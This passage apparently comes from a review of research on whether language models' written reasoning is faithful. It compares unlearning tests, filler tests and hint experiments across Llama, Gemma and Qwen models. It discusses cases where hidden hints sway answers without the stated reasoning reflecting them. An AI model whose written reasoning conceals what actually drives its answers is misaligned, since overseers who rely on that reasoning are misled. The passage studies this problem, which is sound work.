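Unlearning an unrelated sentence had little effect on the probability of the original step, so most of those changes must have had another cause. Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract them, which leaves 14 percentage points of the original 36. Subtraction overcorrects somewhat, because losing the step would also have changed some of the answers that the side effects changed. If *r* is the rate for the real step, *s* the rate for the unrelated sentence, and the two causes act independently, the effect of the step's content is

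(*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*) = (0.363 − 0.221)/(1 − 0.221) ≈ 0.18.

With either correction, unlearning changes fewer of this model's answers than inserted mistakes do. This removes much of the support, for this model, for the claim that text edits underestimate faithfulness. The comparison is still uneven because Tutek and colleagues did not run a matching control for the inserted mistakes, such as a harmless rewording.

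Side effects could also explain other results that Tutek and colleagues offer as evidence of faithfulness. They found that answers changed more often when unlearning was stronger (*r* = 0.935), but stronger unlearning should also cause more side effects. After unlearning, the models' new reasoning supported a different answer in 67 to 94 percent of cases. They had selected cases in which the model's answer had already changed both with and without reasoning, so a high rate is unsurprising.

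In Llama 3 70B, unlearning real steps changed 23 percent of answers, and unlearning unrelated sentences changed 21 percent. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer. That is possible, but they reused training settings from the 8B model, which may not have suited a model almost nine times as large. Tutek and colleagues also list alternative routes among the reasons an answer might not change, along with failed unlearning and unfaithful reasoning. Like deleting sentences from the text, removing knowledge one sentence at a time can miss a step the model uses if another route leads to the same answer.

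### Tests with a known answer

None of these experiments has an independent record of how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava try to create one by teaching two copies of a model different false facts. In one task, the copies must count the fruits among an apple, a dog and a grape. One copy has learned that the apple is an animal and the dog is a fruit, so both copies answer two, but for different reasons.

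In most of their tests, the researchers gave the model the false fact in the prompt. This is convenient, but the model can still read the fact there after an edit removes it from the explanation. When they introduced the fact by changing the weights instead, all the measures did somewhat worse, though their relative performance was similar.

They also checked whether each copy had learned the false facts by testing whether the matching explanation was less surprising to it than the other one. It nearly always was in the fact-checking task, but less than half the time in an analogy task, so the supposedly known answer may often be wrong there.

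The first version of the study, from February 2025, favored paraphrasing. The November version counts ties as half a success instead of a failure, and concludes that the filler test performs best overall, though the best measure still varies by task and model. Such a large change in the ranking is a reason to be cautious about any single measure, including the filler test.

Leaving the explanation intact didn't guarantee better results. One measure in the study, CC-SHAP, compares each input word's contribution to the answer with its contribution to the explanation. In the first version of the study, CC-SHAP favored the matching explanation on the analogies 94 percent of the time for Gemma but only 32 percent for Qwen. Zaman and Srivastava didn't test probes, patching or unlearning, so it is unknown whether those would do better.

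### Inside and outside tests on the same reasoning

In their later study of chains that omit a hint, Zaman and Srivastava ran both the filler test and the unlearning test. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the eligible chains were classed as faithful under the unlearning test, and usually fewer under the filler test. For Gemma 3 4B, the order was reversed. Zaman and Srivastava take this disagreement as a sign that no single measure fully captures faithfulness.

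Side effects probably explain part of it. When Mitsuhashi and colleagues made the same Llama model unlearn unrelated sentences, 46 percent of its answers changed, though the questions had no hints. The two tests also cover mostly different chains, because a chain passes the filler test only if the answer changes without the chain, and such chains are usually ineligible for the unlearning test.

The same study includes a comparison that needs neither dots nor altered weights. Let *x* be a question, *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, and *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ the question with a hint and the reasoning it produces. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then

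direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The direct effect measures what the hint does when the reasoning stays the same, and the indirect effect measures what the hinted reasoning does when the model has no access to the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. This agrees with Macar and colleagues' transplant experiment. However, some chains may have stated the hinted answer outright, which would let the model copy it.

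The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer given in the prompt's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was black squares marking the suggested option. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.
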